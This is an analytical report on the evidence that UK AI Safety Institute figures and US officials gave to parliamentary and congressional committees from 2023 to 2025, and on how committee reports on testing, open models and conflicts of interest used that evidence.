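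Some private briefings leave evidence. Ministers may mention them in answers to written questions, and chairs may refer to them in letters, as Liam Byrne did when he complained about the wait for a meeting with the UK institute. Interviews can establish that a briefing took place even if nobody will discuss its contents. Without such evidence, the influence of private briefings is unknown, and it would be a mistake to assume there was none.

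## What did the UK institute's leaders tell committees in 2023 and 2024?

Searches have found only one appearance by a leader of the UK institute or the Taskforce between 2023 and the institute's renaming in February 2025. Ian Hogarth answered questions from the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 12 September 2023, two months before the Taskforce became the institute. He gave peers forecasts and judgements but no test results. Most of what Parliament heard about testing that year came from people who did not run the institute.

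### Ian Hogarth's evidence to the Lords

Hogarth spoke at the first hearing of an inquiry into large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The committee wanted to know how these models would develop over the next three years and whether the government was handling them well. He testified alongside Jean Innes, the incoming head of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science; Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge; and Ben Brooks, head of public policy at Stability AI, a British company that releases open models, which anyone can download and adapt.

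The table sorts Hogarth's main claims, which come from the transcript in the Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023).

| Subject | What Hogarth said | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | New models could have up to a million times more of it within a decade | Forecast |
| Spread of models | There would probably be ten models on the scale of GPT-4 by mid-2024 | Forecast |
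| Capabilities | They would be "breathtaking", and AI was underhyped | Forecast |
| Catastrophic risk | Models could make cyber-attacks and biological attacks easier | Judgement |
| Who sets the frontier | Private companies, which also assess the safety of their own models | Judgement |
| Staff | The Taskforce had ten researchers with frontier expertise | Fact about his own team |
| Access to companies' models | Nothing | None |

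### Computing power and the spread of models

Hogarth based his forecasts on computing power. He cited "The Bitter Lesson", an essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, for the idea that only making use of more computation matters in AI in the long run. He said a model in 2023 could use 100 million times as much computing power as one from ten years earlier. He thought growth might slow, but told peers to assume that computing power could still increase as much as a millionfold over the next decade, because there was so much money to be made. Investment in companies trying to build super-intelligent AI had already risen from $20 million to $20 billion in ten years.

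A millionfold increase in ten years means quadrupling every year, compared with earlier growth of about sixfold a year. At that rate, the largest models of September 2026 would have had about 60 times the computing power of those Hogarth was describing. His forecast runs to 2033, so it can't be judged yet, and even an interim check is difficult because developers often don't publish their figures. Two months after Hogarth's session, the prime minister's representative on AI could give MPs only a "rumoured" cost for training GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model.

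The top of Hogarth's range looks too high on cost alone. He told the committee that a frontier model cost about $100 million to train. A million times that is $100 trillion, roughly the world's annual economic output. Even if computing became a hundred times cheaper, a single training run would cost $1 trillion. Hogarth said "as much as", which allows for a far smaller increase, but he did not give peers a central estimate. He also at one point mentioned a rise of ten orders of magnitude, or ten billion times, over an unspecified period.

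Hogarth's other main forecast was that rivals would catch up with GPT-4, with about ten models on its scale by the middle of 2024. He based this on GPT-3. No other model was as large when OpenAI trained it, but by September 2023, he said, there "must be 100-plus", which sounds more like an estimate than a count. Anthropic and Google had both released rivals to GPT-4 by mid-2024, so he was right about the direction. Whether there were ten depends on what "scale" means, and Hogarth did not say whether he meant computing power, cost or ability. These measures can give different counts because newer models can match the ability of older ones with less computing power.

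Lord Hall asked whether only a few countries and companies would be able to keep up with growth on this scale. Hogarth found this hard to answer because computing was also getting cheaper and more people could build models. Many developers can reach the level that was new two years ago even while very few can pay for the next one.

Brooks thought the race to build larger models distracted from work on adapted and smaller models, which might matter more. Some developers were taking open models that someone else had trained at great expense and adapting them for particular tasks, sometimes within days, while others were building models small enough to run on a phone. Brooks had a commercial reason to make this argument, and Hogarth pointed out that companies release open models for business reasons as well as public-spirited ones.

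Hogarth gave one of his longest answers on open and closed models. He worried about closed models, which their developers keep to themselves, because outsiders could not find out what data had gone into them and because the leading company could use its profits to stay ahead. He also worried that nobody could take back an open model once it was released. People had already adapted open image generators to produce child sexual abuse material. This was the most concrete evidence of harm from AI in his testimony, though it did not come from the Taskforce's research.

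Brooks agreed with much of this but did not think the government had to choose between open and closed. Lawrence was more worried about leaving control with large technology companies, which he called "autocracy by the back door".

### Capabilities and catastrophic risk

When Lord Hall asked what was hype and what was reality, Hogarth said AI was "underhyped" because people do not think intuitively in exponentials. He expected the next decade's computing power to bring new abilities because the last decade's had, and noted that language models could already operate software tools and help to model proteins.

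This forecast is nearly impossible to score because he did not name an ability and a date. Later official statements tend to support it. In November 2026 the institute's directors warned the prime minister that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to control them. But independent evidence would be more convincing than the same organisation's view three years later.

Hogarth was more specific about the nature of catastrophic risks than about their likelihood. He told peers that a model that is good at writing software can also help with a cyber-attack, and that one that is good at manipulating biology could make a biological attack easier. He based the warning on briefings and on concerns from people working at the frontier. He also described the WannaCry attack on the National Health Service, which he said had caused £90 million of damage and shut down processes at more than 80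 NHS trusts. WannaCry illustrates how a serious cyber-attack can affect patients, but it isn't evidence of how much a language model would help an attacker.

Hogarth gave no probability for these risks, and he did not discuss human extinction or AI systems escaping human control. The government has since come to share his concern about cyber-attacks. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, warned that an AI breach of British cyber defences was likely. Hogarth's evidence on biological attacks is harder to assess, because the committee heard no measurement of how much a model could help an attacker.

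Baroness Harding, who had spent months working on online safety, was not satisfied with this emphasis. Hogarth's advisory board included the head of GCHQ, a deputy national security adviser and two leading AI researchers, but no ethicist and nobody from civil society. She doubted that a team of AI researchers could design good safeguards without other disciplines. Hogarth, who was 11 weeks into the job, asked for patience and pointed to another board member, the GP Helen Stokes-Lampard. He called it "a sequencing challenge" and said the Taskforce would deal with national security first while it built up capacity in other areas.

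### Companies, staff and missing questions about access

Hogarth said the Taskforce was meant to give the state its own expertise. Leading researchers had left universities for companies such as DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which could provide the money and computing power they needed. The same companies then decided whether their models were safe. OpenAI had published a "system card" summarising its tests of GPT-4, which Hogarth thought was an honest effort. But he did not want the public to depend on companies "marking their own homework".

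This was a fairly safe judgement, because all four witnesses could see that companies led the field. It has held up well. By September 2026 the government had a much larger team of testers, but it still missed the pre-release evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 because Anthropic did not provide the model.

Hogarth could speak with most authority about recruitment. When he arrived, the department had one researcher with a machine-learning background. Eleven weeks later there were ten with frontier expertise, although companies were offering such people ten times as much to stay in the private sector. When Harding observed that the Taskforce's £100 million budget buys quite a lot of researchers, Hogarth replied, "How many should we have?"

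The AI Safety Institute grew as he had promised, from 23 technical researchers in its February 2024 progress report to more than 30 by May.

Lawrence said he felt "a little annoyed" to hear that the government had lacked expertise, because he had advised it for seven years. He also thought £100 million was attracting too much attention, when the national research funder, UKRI, spent about £7 billion a year. His objection suggests that Hogarth understated the expertise the government already had, though it doesn't disprove Hogarth's point, since an outside adviser cannot spend months testing a model.

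Peers also asked about Hogarth's interests, because he had invested in AI companies. He told them he was unpaid, had gone through every investment with the department's most senior civil servant and was selling those that created a conflict. Baroness Stowell, the chair, wanted the department to publish the arrangements, and he welcomed that.

Nobody asked Hogarth which models the Taskforce could test, although the prime minister had announced over the summer that three leading developers would give it access. Hogarth spoke of being able to "start to mark the homework", but did not say whether any company had given his staff access, or on what terms. Had peers asked, they could have learned whether the experts he was recruiting had any models to test.

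### What MPs heard after the Bletchley summit

On 8 November 2023, a week after the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, two witnesses told MPs more about the institute's testing than Hogarth had told the Lords. The witnesses in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023) were Matt Clifford, an investor who had represented the prime minister in preparing the summit, and Emran Mian, the senior DSIT official responsible for digital technology. Neither led the institute, so the session does not count as an appearance by one of its leaders.

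Clifford described an agreement under which nine developers would let a group of governments, including the G7, test their next models for the most extreme risks before release. He said the companies' own tests were not enough because companies do not know what the security services know about cyber and biological threats, and because they lose money for every month that a finished model stays off the market. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4, but it had little competition at the time, and Clifford doubted that it could afford to wait that long again.

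The agreement had no legal force. "In theory, they can renege and walk away from it tomorrow," Clifford told Dawn Butler, a Labour MP.

He also said the institute had not asked for model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that anyone would need to run or alter it independently. Its principle was to test each model in the form the public would get. If people could use a model only through a chatbot, testers would need at least the chatbot. If a company let customers fine-tune a model (train it further for a particular purpose), testers would have to do that too. An open model would need testing in full.

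This approach is sensible for judging an ordinary release, but it leaves out what a thief could do with stolen weights. Clifford thought many of the companies would say chatbot access did not go far enough.

Stephen Metcalfe, a Conservative MP, worried that a model might pick up ideas from the tests that would help an attacker. Clifford replied that the institute's agreements provided for "logging-free access", under which the company would not use the testers' inputs in any future version. A committee can get this kind of technical detail from a witness who knows the terms of access, but probably not from a general statement of policy.

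Clifford told MPs that the danger from existing models was "relatively low". He was concerned about the models due in 2024, which he expected to have received 10 to 100 times as much investment as GPT-4. Neither governments nor developers could say in advance what those models would be able to do. Clifford's evidence is compatible with Hogarth's, but it gave MPs a clearer distinction between present and future danger than peers had been given.

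### The only specific finding

Clifford also gave the only specific test finding in these sessions. Staff had opened each of the summit's roundtables with a presentation of early work, and one showed that a model gave less ambitious advice when cues suggested that the person asking was working class. Clifford did not say what the advice was about, which model gave it, how many times staff had run the test or how large the difference was, so MPs could not tell how serious the problem was.

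Mian acknowledged to the committee that much of this work had not been peer reviewed, and said the institute's researchers knew that. When Butler asked whether the institute was ready, he said it was "in many ways" fully up and running, but he would not say it was fully operational when she asked.

The government claimed in 2025 that the institute's new name reflected long-standing priorities. Hogarth's evidence partly supports that claim, because he had told the Lords that national security came first. But Clifford's example of the social-class test shows that staff were also working on bias, which he told MPs he regarded as a safety risk, so the renaming did more than describe the institute's existing work.

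Butler asked whether the committee could see the presentations, in private if necessary, and Mian promised to respond later. When Tracey Crouch, a Conservative MP, asked whether the government was ruling out an AI bill, he replied, in line with the Osmotherly Rules, that it was not his place as an official to do that and that he was there to set out the policy of the ministers who had sent him.

### Ministers on testing and access

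Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, made the arrangements sound firmer in evidence to the Lords on 28 November. According to the Communications and Digital Committee, he said the largest AI companies had "all agreed to hand over their safety plans and models to us for evaluation". "Hand over" was loose wording at best, because Clifford had told MPs three weeks earlier that the institute was not asking for the models' weights.

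Camrose added that the companies had agreed to this "uniquely" with Britain. He may have meant the earlier deal with three developers, because the summit agreement that Clifford described involved several governments. Camrose confirmed that no Chinese company had signed up to testing with the UK.

The Bishop of Leeds asked what would happen if a business declined to follow the government's safety suggestions. Camrose replied that the business might be breaking an existing rule and that, if it wasn't, its refusal would be evidence that the government needed to regulate quickly. He did not name any power the institute itself could use.

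Sam Cannicott, one of the officials beside him, was more modest. He told peers that the ability to evaluate frontier models was still almost entirely in industry, and that the government was building its own. The tests would also cover harms to society, such as manipulation.

Two weeks later the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked Michelle Donelan, the science secretary, whether testing had begun. She said the institute had evaluated some earlier models, but the next generation was not yet ready. She did not name the models or report a result. She offered the committee a private showing of the summit demonstrations in the new year, apparently the material Butler had asked for. It is not clear whether the showing went ahead.

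### Letters and published results in 2024

The institute's published plans broadly matched this evidence. The November 2023 paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology assigned the institute the same testing and research work that Mian and the ministers described, but it described the institute's dependence on cooperation from companies more carefully than Camrose did. Buckley (2024) reports in *Second Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute*, a summary for the trade body techUK, that the institute's second progress report also mentioned the Bletchley demonstrations.

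In 2024 ministers wrote to the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee about the institute. The committee's *Correspondence from the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2024) includes a February letter on how the institute approached evaluations. The committee published another letter, dated 28 March, about the British and American institutes. In January 2025 Peter Kyle, of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, wrote to the committee's chair about the International AI Safety Report and noted that the institute had hosted the report's secretariat. A letter can describe a testing method more precisely than a spoken answer, but MPs can't stop to ask what a phrase means, as they can when questioning a witness.

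On 20 May 2024, the institute released its fourth progress report and its first technical blog post, which revealed vulnerabilities in models it had tested in April (Buckley, 2024, *Fourth Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute*). This gave committees more to ask about, but Rishi Sunak called a general election two days later. The Commons committees soon stopped work, leaving little time for a director to explain the results to them in public.

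Select committees returned that autumn, but web searches up to February 2025 found no other witness from the institute and no written evidence in its name. Oliver Ilott, the director, would have been an obvious witness, as would Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, or Geoffrey Irving, the research director, who could have answered detailed questions about the tests. The searches could have missed a witness listed only in a committee's own index.

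The same caution applies to Parliament's joint committees of MPs and peers. The Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy's *Defending Democracy* inquiry ran from January to May 2024 and produced a letter to the prime minister. Its subject overlapped with the institute's early interest in manipulation and trust in democratic institutions, but no evidence from the institute to this inquiry has come to light either.

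## What did the 2024 committee reports do with that evidence?

Two parliamentary committees published reports on AI in the first half of 2024. The Lords Communications and Digital Committee often cited Ian Hogarth, but it based its biggest requests about the institute on other people's evidence. The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee was concerned that the institute had been unable to test some companies' models, although searches have found no sign that any of the institute's leaders had testified to the committee.

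### How often peers cited Hogarth

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published *Large language models and generative AI* on 2 February 2024, less than five months after questioning Hogarth. It had heard 41 witnesses and received more than 900 pages of written evidence. Nine of the report's roughly 430 footnotes refer to Hogarth's answers. A tenth gives the number of a question he answered but doesn't name him, and one sentence about his evidence has no footnote.

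That is a lot for one witness. By the same count, Viscount Camrose, the AI minister, has about 18 footnotes and Dame Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, has eight. Of the witnesses who appeared with Hogarth, Neil Lawrence has five, Ben Brooks four and Jean Innes three. The counts are slightly imprecise because some footnotes give only a question number.

Direct quotations are a poor guide to influence. Only two of the nine footnotes that cite Hogarth go with direct quotations. Another two support the point that government needs closer links with industry, and one refers to a discussion of his investments. The other four support the peers' own statements about what AI could do in the wrong hands and about the dangers of open models.

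### What peers took from him

Peers stated as a finding that models would get bigger and more capable. They then quoted Hogarth's forecast of up to a millionfold increase in computing power and the "breath-taking capabilities" it would bring, but presented the size of the increase only as his opinion.

Peers took other numbers from different sources. The report says computing power grew by a factor of 55 million over the past decade, using a government paper published after his hearing instead of his figure of 100 million. It also uses an estimate from Epoch, a research group, that the best models could cost between $600 million and $3 billion to develop over the next three years. It leaves out his prediction about the number of rivals to GPT-4.

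The report doesn't name Hogarth when it uses the WannaCry attack on the National Health Service, which he had described, to show how much damage a moderate improvement in hackers' abilities could do. Its footnote cites a Sky News story with a slightly different estimate of the damage. Hogarth may have given members the idea, but the attack is so well known that another witness or a member of the committee's staff could easily have thought of it.

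His influence is easier to see in what the committee wrote about open models. The committee cites only him for its statement that their developers have fewer ways to recall or fix a harmful product. It also cites only him for the statement that people were already using image generators to make realistic child sexual abuse material, then supports this with work by the Stanford Internet Observatory and the Internet Watch Foundation. He is listed first among the sources for the concern that easily customised models could spread beyond anyone's control.

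The committee concluded that this spread was a "credible security risk", but that banning open models would be disproportionate and probably wouldn't work. It asked the institute to develop ways to identify and track models after release, and to set standard expectations for documentation. It also asked the institute to review how far developers of some types of model could safely publish the code, weights and training data.

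This is the best evidence of Hogarth's influence, because a concern he raised appears in both a finding and a recommendation. But Google DeepMind had also told the committee in writing that the spread of capabilities from an open model could not be reversed, and Camrose was worried about what malicious people might do with the next generation. The committee could therefore have written much the same passage without Hogarth's evidence.

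### Did he persuade peers about regulatory capture?

Press accounts say the committee used Hogarth's concern about private companies setting the frontier to argue against regulatory capture. The committee used that term to mean policy that favours a few companies over the public, either because the companies lobby for it or because officials depend on a narrow group of private experts.

The report does not support this. Peers based the warning on sources including Lawrence, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. The passage cites Hogarth only as a witness who wanted closer links between government and industry. The committee treated the demand for such links, including exchanges of staff, as a sign of growing private-sector influence. The passage omits his complaint about companies marking their own homework, which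 would have suited the argument better.

Peers agreed that the government needed outside expertise and did not reject what he had said about links with industry, but they wanted safeguards, such as formal challenges to policy from people outside the team that wrote it. In the report's summary, they called for stronger governance in both the science department and the institute. Their full recommendation mentions the department and regulators but not the institute, so ministers replying to it line by line would not have had to say what the institute should change.

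The committee also raised the related problem of conflicts of interest, using Hogarth's investments in AI companies as its example. The department had announced in June 2023 that he would sell some holdings, but it set no deadline for confirming the sales and published little about the other arrangements.

The committee questioned Hogarth about his investments in public and spoke to Sarah Munby, the department's most senior civil servant, in private. Baroness Stowell, the chair, wrote to Munby ten days after the hearing and again in November. Peers said they were reassured by how seriously the government took the matter, and that nothing suggested a link between Hogarth's investments and the later changes in policy. They still recommended that people appointed to prominent AI jobs be required to confirm publicly, within six months, that they had dealt with their conflicts of interest, a deadline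 Hogarth would already have passed when the report came out.

This recommendation has the clearest connection to his appearance, though it came from his position, not from anything he told peers about AI.

### Where the committee disagreed with him

Hogarth had said there was "a certain urgency to the national security challenge" and wanted to deal with it before turning to the opportunities. Peers quoted him but disagreed in their next conclusion, writing that the government's attention was "shifting too far towards a narrow view of high-stakes AI safety".

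They supported this with a timeline of decisions from 2023. In April the government gave the Taskforce £100 million to build British AI capabilities and encourage people to adopt safe models. By September it had renamed the team to emphasise risks at the frontier and disbanded two bodies with wider remits, the AI Council and the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. When the Taskforce became the institute in November, the work on British capabilities and public-sector use stayed in the department.

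Several witnesses made the same point. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, told peers that the government had "pivoted" to a narrow focus on safety and security risks. Moez Draief of Mozilla.ai, a company that promotes open models, argued that people often learn the skills needed for safety work by building commercial models, so a country without an AI industry would struggle to lead on safety. McLean disagreed and thought the work was still balanced, but Camrose accepted that the government's "tone" had veered between innovation and risk.

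The press accounts are therefore broadly right that the committee thought ministers were too preoccupied with catastrophe. But the committee wanted more work on catastrophic risk, although the accounts can give the impression that it wanted less. It used the government's definition of a catastrophic risk, an event that kills more than 1,000 people or costs tens of billions of pounds. It thought such an event unlikely within three years, but could not rule one out and called the lack of warning signs an "intelligence blind spot". It was sceptical instead about existential risk, a threat to human life worldwide, which it considered highly unlikely to materialise within a decade.

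Peers also urged the government to give the institute a more balanced group of advisers, including ethicists and social scientists. The recommendation has no footnote, but it addresses almost exactly the complaint Baroness Harding had made to Hogarth about his advisory board. The hearing may have mattered here because Hogarth's answer did not satisfy Harding.

### Whose evidence supported the larger requests

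McLean's evidence had a clearer effect on what the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee asked the institute to do. She told peers that scientists knew what to watch for before a pandemic, but that for catastrophic AI risks "we do not have that spelled out". The committee quoted her at length and made the lack of defined warning signs one of its findings. It asked the institute to publish, as an "immediate priority", an assessment of how catastrophe could come about and what the warning signs would be.

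She had also told them that this was part of the institute's work, so the committee was partly asking for something the institute was already supposed to be doing. Hogarth's contribution to this part of the report is the sentence without a footnote, about the government taking catastrophic risk very seriously. His team would have to find the warning signs, but the report contains nothing from him about what they might be.

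Under the same recommendation, the institute would find ways to encourage developers to build systems that are "safe by design". That probably came from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who had contrasted designing safe systems with trying to make a system safe after it is built, which he thought didn't work.

The most ambitious recommendation was to require safety tests of the most powerful models. Developers would share the results with the government, which could enforce safety recommendations, suspend a release, recall a model or make websites take it down. The institute would develop the tests with industry, regulators and civil society, taking care not to shut smaller companies and open models out of the market.

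That part of the report does not cite Hogarth and bases much of its argument on Camrose's answers about the lack of testing agreements with Chinese companies and about developers who ignored the government's advice. The committee could find no clear powers to make a developer comply. It also pointed to the recent upheaval at OpenAI, which had shown that the people who made promises to the government could lose their jobs overnight. It concluded that relying on voluntary agreements in the long term would be "naïve".

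This is in some tension with its conclusion that extensive legislation aimed only at large language models would be premature, because a power to stop a company from releasing a model would almost certainly need an act of Parliament. Peers may have had in mind a short act or a wider law on AI, but they did not say how the government should create the powers.

Sam Cannicott, one of Camrose's officials, told the committee that the institute would study harms to society and involve professional ethicists. The committee quoted a warning from Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models, that complex social issues were "frankly impossible" to quantify or evaluate robustly, but still recommended that the institute develop "robust techniques" for identifying and reducing such harms.

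Camrose had said the institute was looking into who should be liable when an AI model causes harm. John McDermid, a specialist in safety-critical systems at York, suggested sending part of that question to the Law Commission, the independent body that reviews the law. The Lords committee recommended that the Commission, rather than the institute, review all of it. A suggestion this specific is easier to trace to a witness than a general worry about AI.

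In a letter to the committee in December 2023, after the hearings, Camrose said that the institute had £35.5 million for that financial year, of which 13.4%, or less than £5 million, was for running costs such as salaries. Hogarth had told peers how hard it was to match private-sector salaries, and the figures showed how little of the money was available for pay.

### What members said in the Lords debate

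The House of Lords debated the report on 21 November 2024, more than nine months after publication. Labour had won the general election in the meantime, so the ministers who responded were not the ones the committee had criticised.

Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024) records the debate on the committee's report. Lord Kamall thanked all the witnesses for "a range of views" and then explained from first principles how the models work. Baroness Healy hoped the new government would welcome the committee's recommendations, since the government wanted AI to bring economic growth and better public services. Lord Vallance, the science minister, replying to the debate, said it was probably the only one he would ever take part in with "exaflops, Eeyore and Tigger in the same sitting".

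These remarks don't credit any particular witness, and thanking everyone is a parliamentary courtesy. The committee's report is better evidence of what influenced peers than a speech made a year later, because they sometimes described their own reactions in it, though it is still an account that members agreed on collectively. After hearing the minister defend the existing approach, for example, they wrote that they were "not convinced" that voluntary agreements would be enough in the long term.

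### The Commons report and the untested models

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had less time. Its report is dated 23 May 2024, the day after Rishi Sunak called the election, and came out on 28 May. It was the last report of that Parliament. The committee's press notice, *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, addressed its conclusions to whoever won the election.

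MPs thought the government was right to leave regulation to the existing regulators in each sector, but said the next government should be ready to legislate if it found gaps in those regulators' powers (Computer Weekly, *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*). This was more cautious than the Lords' request for compulsory tests, because it left ministers to decide whether a gap existed.

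MPs were concerned that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models, and they called on the government to name those developers. It is unclear where this concern came from, but some possible sources are much less likely than others.

Searches suggest that no institute leader appeared before the committee. If so, the source cannot have been a leader's testimony. Matt Clifford and Emran Mian testified too soon after the Bletchley summit to know whether companies would keep their promises. According to Michelle Donelan, the next generation of models was still not ready that December, so if a company refused to provide one, it must have done so later.

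The remaining possible sources are press reports, letters and written evidence from the first months of 2024, and press reports seem the most likely. The request to name the developers also suggests this, since MPs would have had less need to make it if a witness had already named them in public. The committee was therefore probably acting on a claim it had not been able to put to the institute. Oliver Ilott, the director at the time, could have told the committee which models his staff had asked for, which they had received and whether access came before or after release.

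### The government's replies and what followed

The Communications and Digital Committee lists the government's reply to the Lords report under 2 May 2024, three months after publication and a month after the usual deadline. Donelan sent Stowell a further response two weeks later, and Stowell was still writing to Munby that October. UK Parliament lists a separate reply to the Commons report, which must have come from Labour ministers because the previous Parliament had ended by then.

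Both replies appear in Parliament's lists, but searches have not found their text. The table's grades for government acceptance are therefore based on what ministers did afterwards. Where those actions don't show whether the government accepted, the entry is "not established".

| Subject | Main evidence | Adopted as a finding | Recommendation | Accepted or acted on by November 2026 | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
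| **Lords report** | | | | | |
| Warning signs of catastrophe | McLean, quoted | Yes | The institute should publish them | Not established | No law needed |
| Spread of open models | Hogarth and others, cited | Yes | The institute should track models after release | Not established | No law needed |
| Institute's advisers | No source cited; Harding had raised it with Hogarth | Yes, as part of a wider criticism | Add ethicists and social scientists | Not established | No law needed |
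| Harms to society | Cannicott, Solaiman and others | Yes | The institute should develop ways to find and reduce them | Partly reversed: it stopped focusing on bias in 2025 | No law needed |
| Voluntary testing | Camrose and others | Yes | Compulsory tests, with powers to stop a release | No | No |
| Conflicts of interest | Hogarth's own position, and letters from the department | Yes | Public confirmation within six months | Not established | No law needed |
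| **Commons report** | | | | | |
| Models the institute could not test | Not established; no known testimony from an institute leader | As a concern | Name the developers | No official list found | No law needed |

Hogarth's evidence on AI reached the third level once, on open models, where he shared the credit with others. The recommendation on conflicts of interest was more about him than based on his evidence.

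Harms to society is the only entry where policy clearly moved away from what a committee had asked for. Peers wanted the institute to look beyond security, but in February 2025 it shifted its focus towards security. Some work on bias may have continued elsewhere in government, but peers had wanted the institute itself to develop the methods.

Compulsory testing was likely to be the hardest recommendation to get accepted. Governments seldom accept recommendations for large changes, and this one would have turned the institute from a research team that companies helped voluntarily into part of a system that could stop them selling a product. Labour ministers did not take it up when MPs and peers asked in 2025 about powers for the institute. By November 2026 the prime minister was warning of the harm AI could do without new rules, but the institute still depended on companies' cooperation.

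The committee's concern about untested models came up again after the committee had ended, when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. That time the press named the company, although MPs had asked for ministers to do so.

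## What has Congress heard from the US institute, and did it shape legislation?

Two web searches and two news searches found no congressional hearing, up to early December 2026, at which Elizabeth Kelly or any later head of the US institute testified. The searches did not cover Congress.gov, the hearing index on the government's publishing site GovInfo, or NIST's own list of testimony, so they could have missed a low-profile session. They are less likely to have missed a prominent one, because trade outlets such as FedScoop and MeriTalk follow the institute closely.

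Congress has still heard a good deal about the institute from other people. Officials from NIST and the Commerce Department described its plans in 2023 and 2024. Since then, Michael Kratsios of the White House science office has answered many of the questions about it. Committees in both chambers have also approved bills to establish the institute in law, though none appears to have been enacted.

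### What officials told committees in 2023 and 2024

Elham Tabassi led NIST's programme on trustworthy AI when she testified to two House Science subcommittees on 18 October 2023, about two weeks before the government announced the institute. Jay Obernolte, who later sponsored the main bill on the institute, chaired one of the subcommittees. Tabassi's written statement, *Balancing Knowledge and Governance* (2023), presented NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and reducing the harm an AI system might do. A 2020 act of Congress had required NIST to produce such a guide.

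Tabassi acknowledged that testers still had much to learn. She wrote that accuracy scores could not settle whether a system was fit to use, because people tolerate fewer errors as the stakes rise. She called NIST's current efforts only a small portion of the research needed to test trustworthy AI. The agency had evaluated fingerprint systems since the 1960s and also tested face recognition, video analysis and text search. Frontier models are harder to test because people can ask them to do almost anything, while those older systems do narrow tasks whose answers testers can usually check.

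NIST wanted future evaluations to identify a system's harms before deployment. About 1,000 people had joined its generative AI working group, which was helping to write voluntary guidelines for developers on subjects including how to check models before release.

When Saif Khan, an adviser to the Commerce Secretary, testified to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 13 December 2023, the institute existed but had no director. He mostly described what it would do. According to *Statement of Saif Khan* (2023), it would write guidance on measuring risks and, with help from the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation, provide places to test the most advanced models. Commerce intended the institute to remain the government's hub for AI safety research and testing after it finished the work President Biden's executive order required. Khan also said another part of the department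 would survey developers about how they built and protected advanced models.

The next day, Republican and Democratic leaders of the House Science Committee wrote to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, about the institute. They asked NIST to take care in how it funded AI safety research (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research*, 2023). Obernolte signed the letter, so he had taken an interest in the institute from its first weeks.

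Locascio testified to the same committee on 22 May 2024. Kelly had been director for three months, and the institute had published its strategic vision the day before. Locascio's (2024) written statement for *Examining NIST's Priorities for 2025 and Beyond* mentions neither Kelly's appointment nor the strategic vision. Locascio was "proud to say" that NIST would house the institute, and she asked for $50 million to pay for the institute and NIST's work under the executive order.

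That was about 3% of the $1.5 billion she wanted for NIST as a whole. She asked for six times as much for buildings, because roof leaks had destroyed microscopes worth millions of dollars and power failures in one Colorado laboratory had forced long restarts.

Much of the questioning was about money. Taylor (2024) reported that NIST had already frozen hiring and cut the number of students and postdoctoral researchers. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, asked whether a further 6% cut proposed by Republicans on the House Appropriations Committee would lead to job losses. Locascio replied, "Yes, we will have to consider that," according to FedScoop's *NIST would ‘have to consider’ workforce reductions if appropriations cut goes through* (2024). She also said, "We can do more with more," according to Nextgov's *NIST’s emerging tech work will be ‘very difficult’ without sustained funding*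 (2024).

The House Science Committee's *Examining NIST's Priorities for 2025 and Beyond* (2024) covered all of NIST's work, from atomic clocks to fentanyl, in one session. The institute was a small part of it, though Kelly could have spent the whole session on the institute. The chairman, Frank Lucas, later sent written questions, which began with the backlog in a government database of software flaws.

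Neither Khan's nor Locascio's written statement includes a result from testing a frontier model. The institute probably had little to report by then, since two months after Locascio's hearing Kelly said her staff were still building its tests.

### What Kelly told a think tank

Kelly gave that description on 31 July 2024 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Gregory Allen, who ran its AI centre, interviewed her. CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024) is a transcript of the event.

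She went further than Locascio had, saying that all the leading developers of frontier models had committed to work with the institute on testing models before release. She said the institute combined testing, guidance and research because too many questions were open to separate them. Even some developers, she said, did not know why their models produced certain outputs, and new capabilities kept surprising them.

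Allen asked why the government should do this when companies already had a commercial reason to make safe products. Kelly answered that the stakes were high and that agencies knew things companies did not. The defence and intelligence agencies understood cyber-attacks, and the departments of Homeland Security, Health and Energy had expertise in biological risks. Matt Clifford had given British MPs a similar reason the previous November.

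Kelly also discussed draft guidance on misuse, which the institute had released the previous Friday. It had seven objectives and 21 recommended practices for keeping people from using advanced models to, for example, carry out cyber-attacks or develop chemical and biological weapons. The public had 45 days to comment. The institute could not enforce the guidance, and Kelly presented that as an advantage, saying a body that didn't regulate could be "nimble".

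The interview was friendly. Allen several times summarised Kelly's position and asked whether he had been fair, and she agreed that he had. He joked that her staff, including the prominent AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, were not "government chumps". A sceptical member of Congress might have asked what would happen if a company broke its commitment, or which models the institute had requested but not received. A hearing would also have required a written statement, which the administration would normally have cleared first.

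On the day of Kelly's CSIS interview, the Senate Commerce Committee approved a bill to authorise her institute. No hearing with her before that vote has come to light. She may have briefed senators privately, but any such briefing, unlike the interview, was not made public.

### Kratsios as the administration's witness

Kratsios first testified on the Trump administration's AI plans at a Senate subcommittee hearing on 10 September 2025. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Hearing 119-284* (2025) is the official record. The White House's AI Action Plan, published that July, had given the US institute, by then known as CAISI, the job of developing standards and evaluating frontier models.

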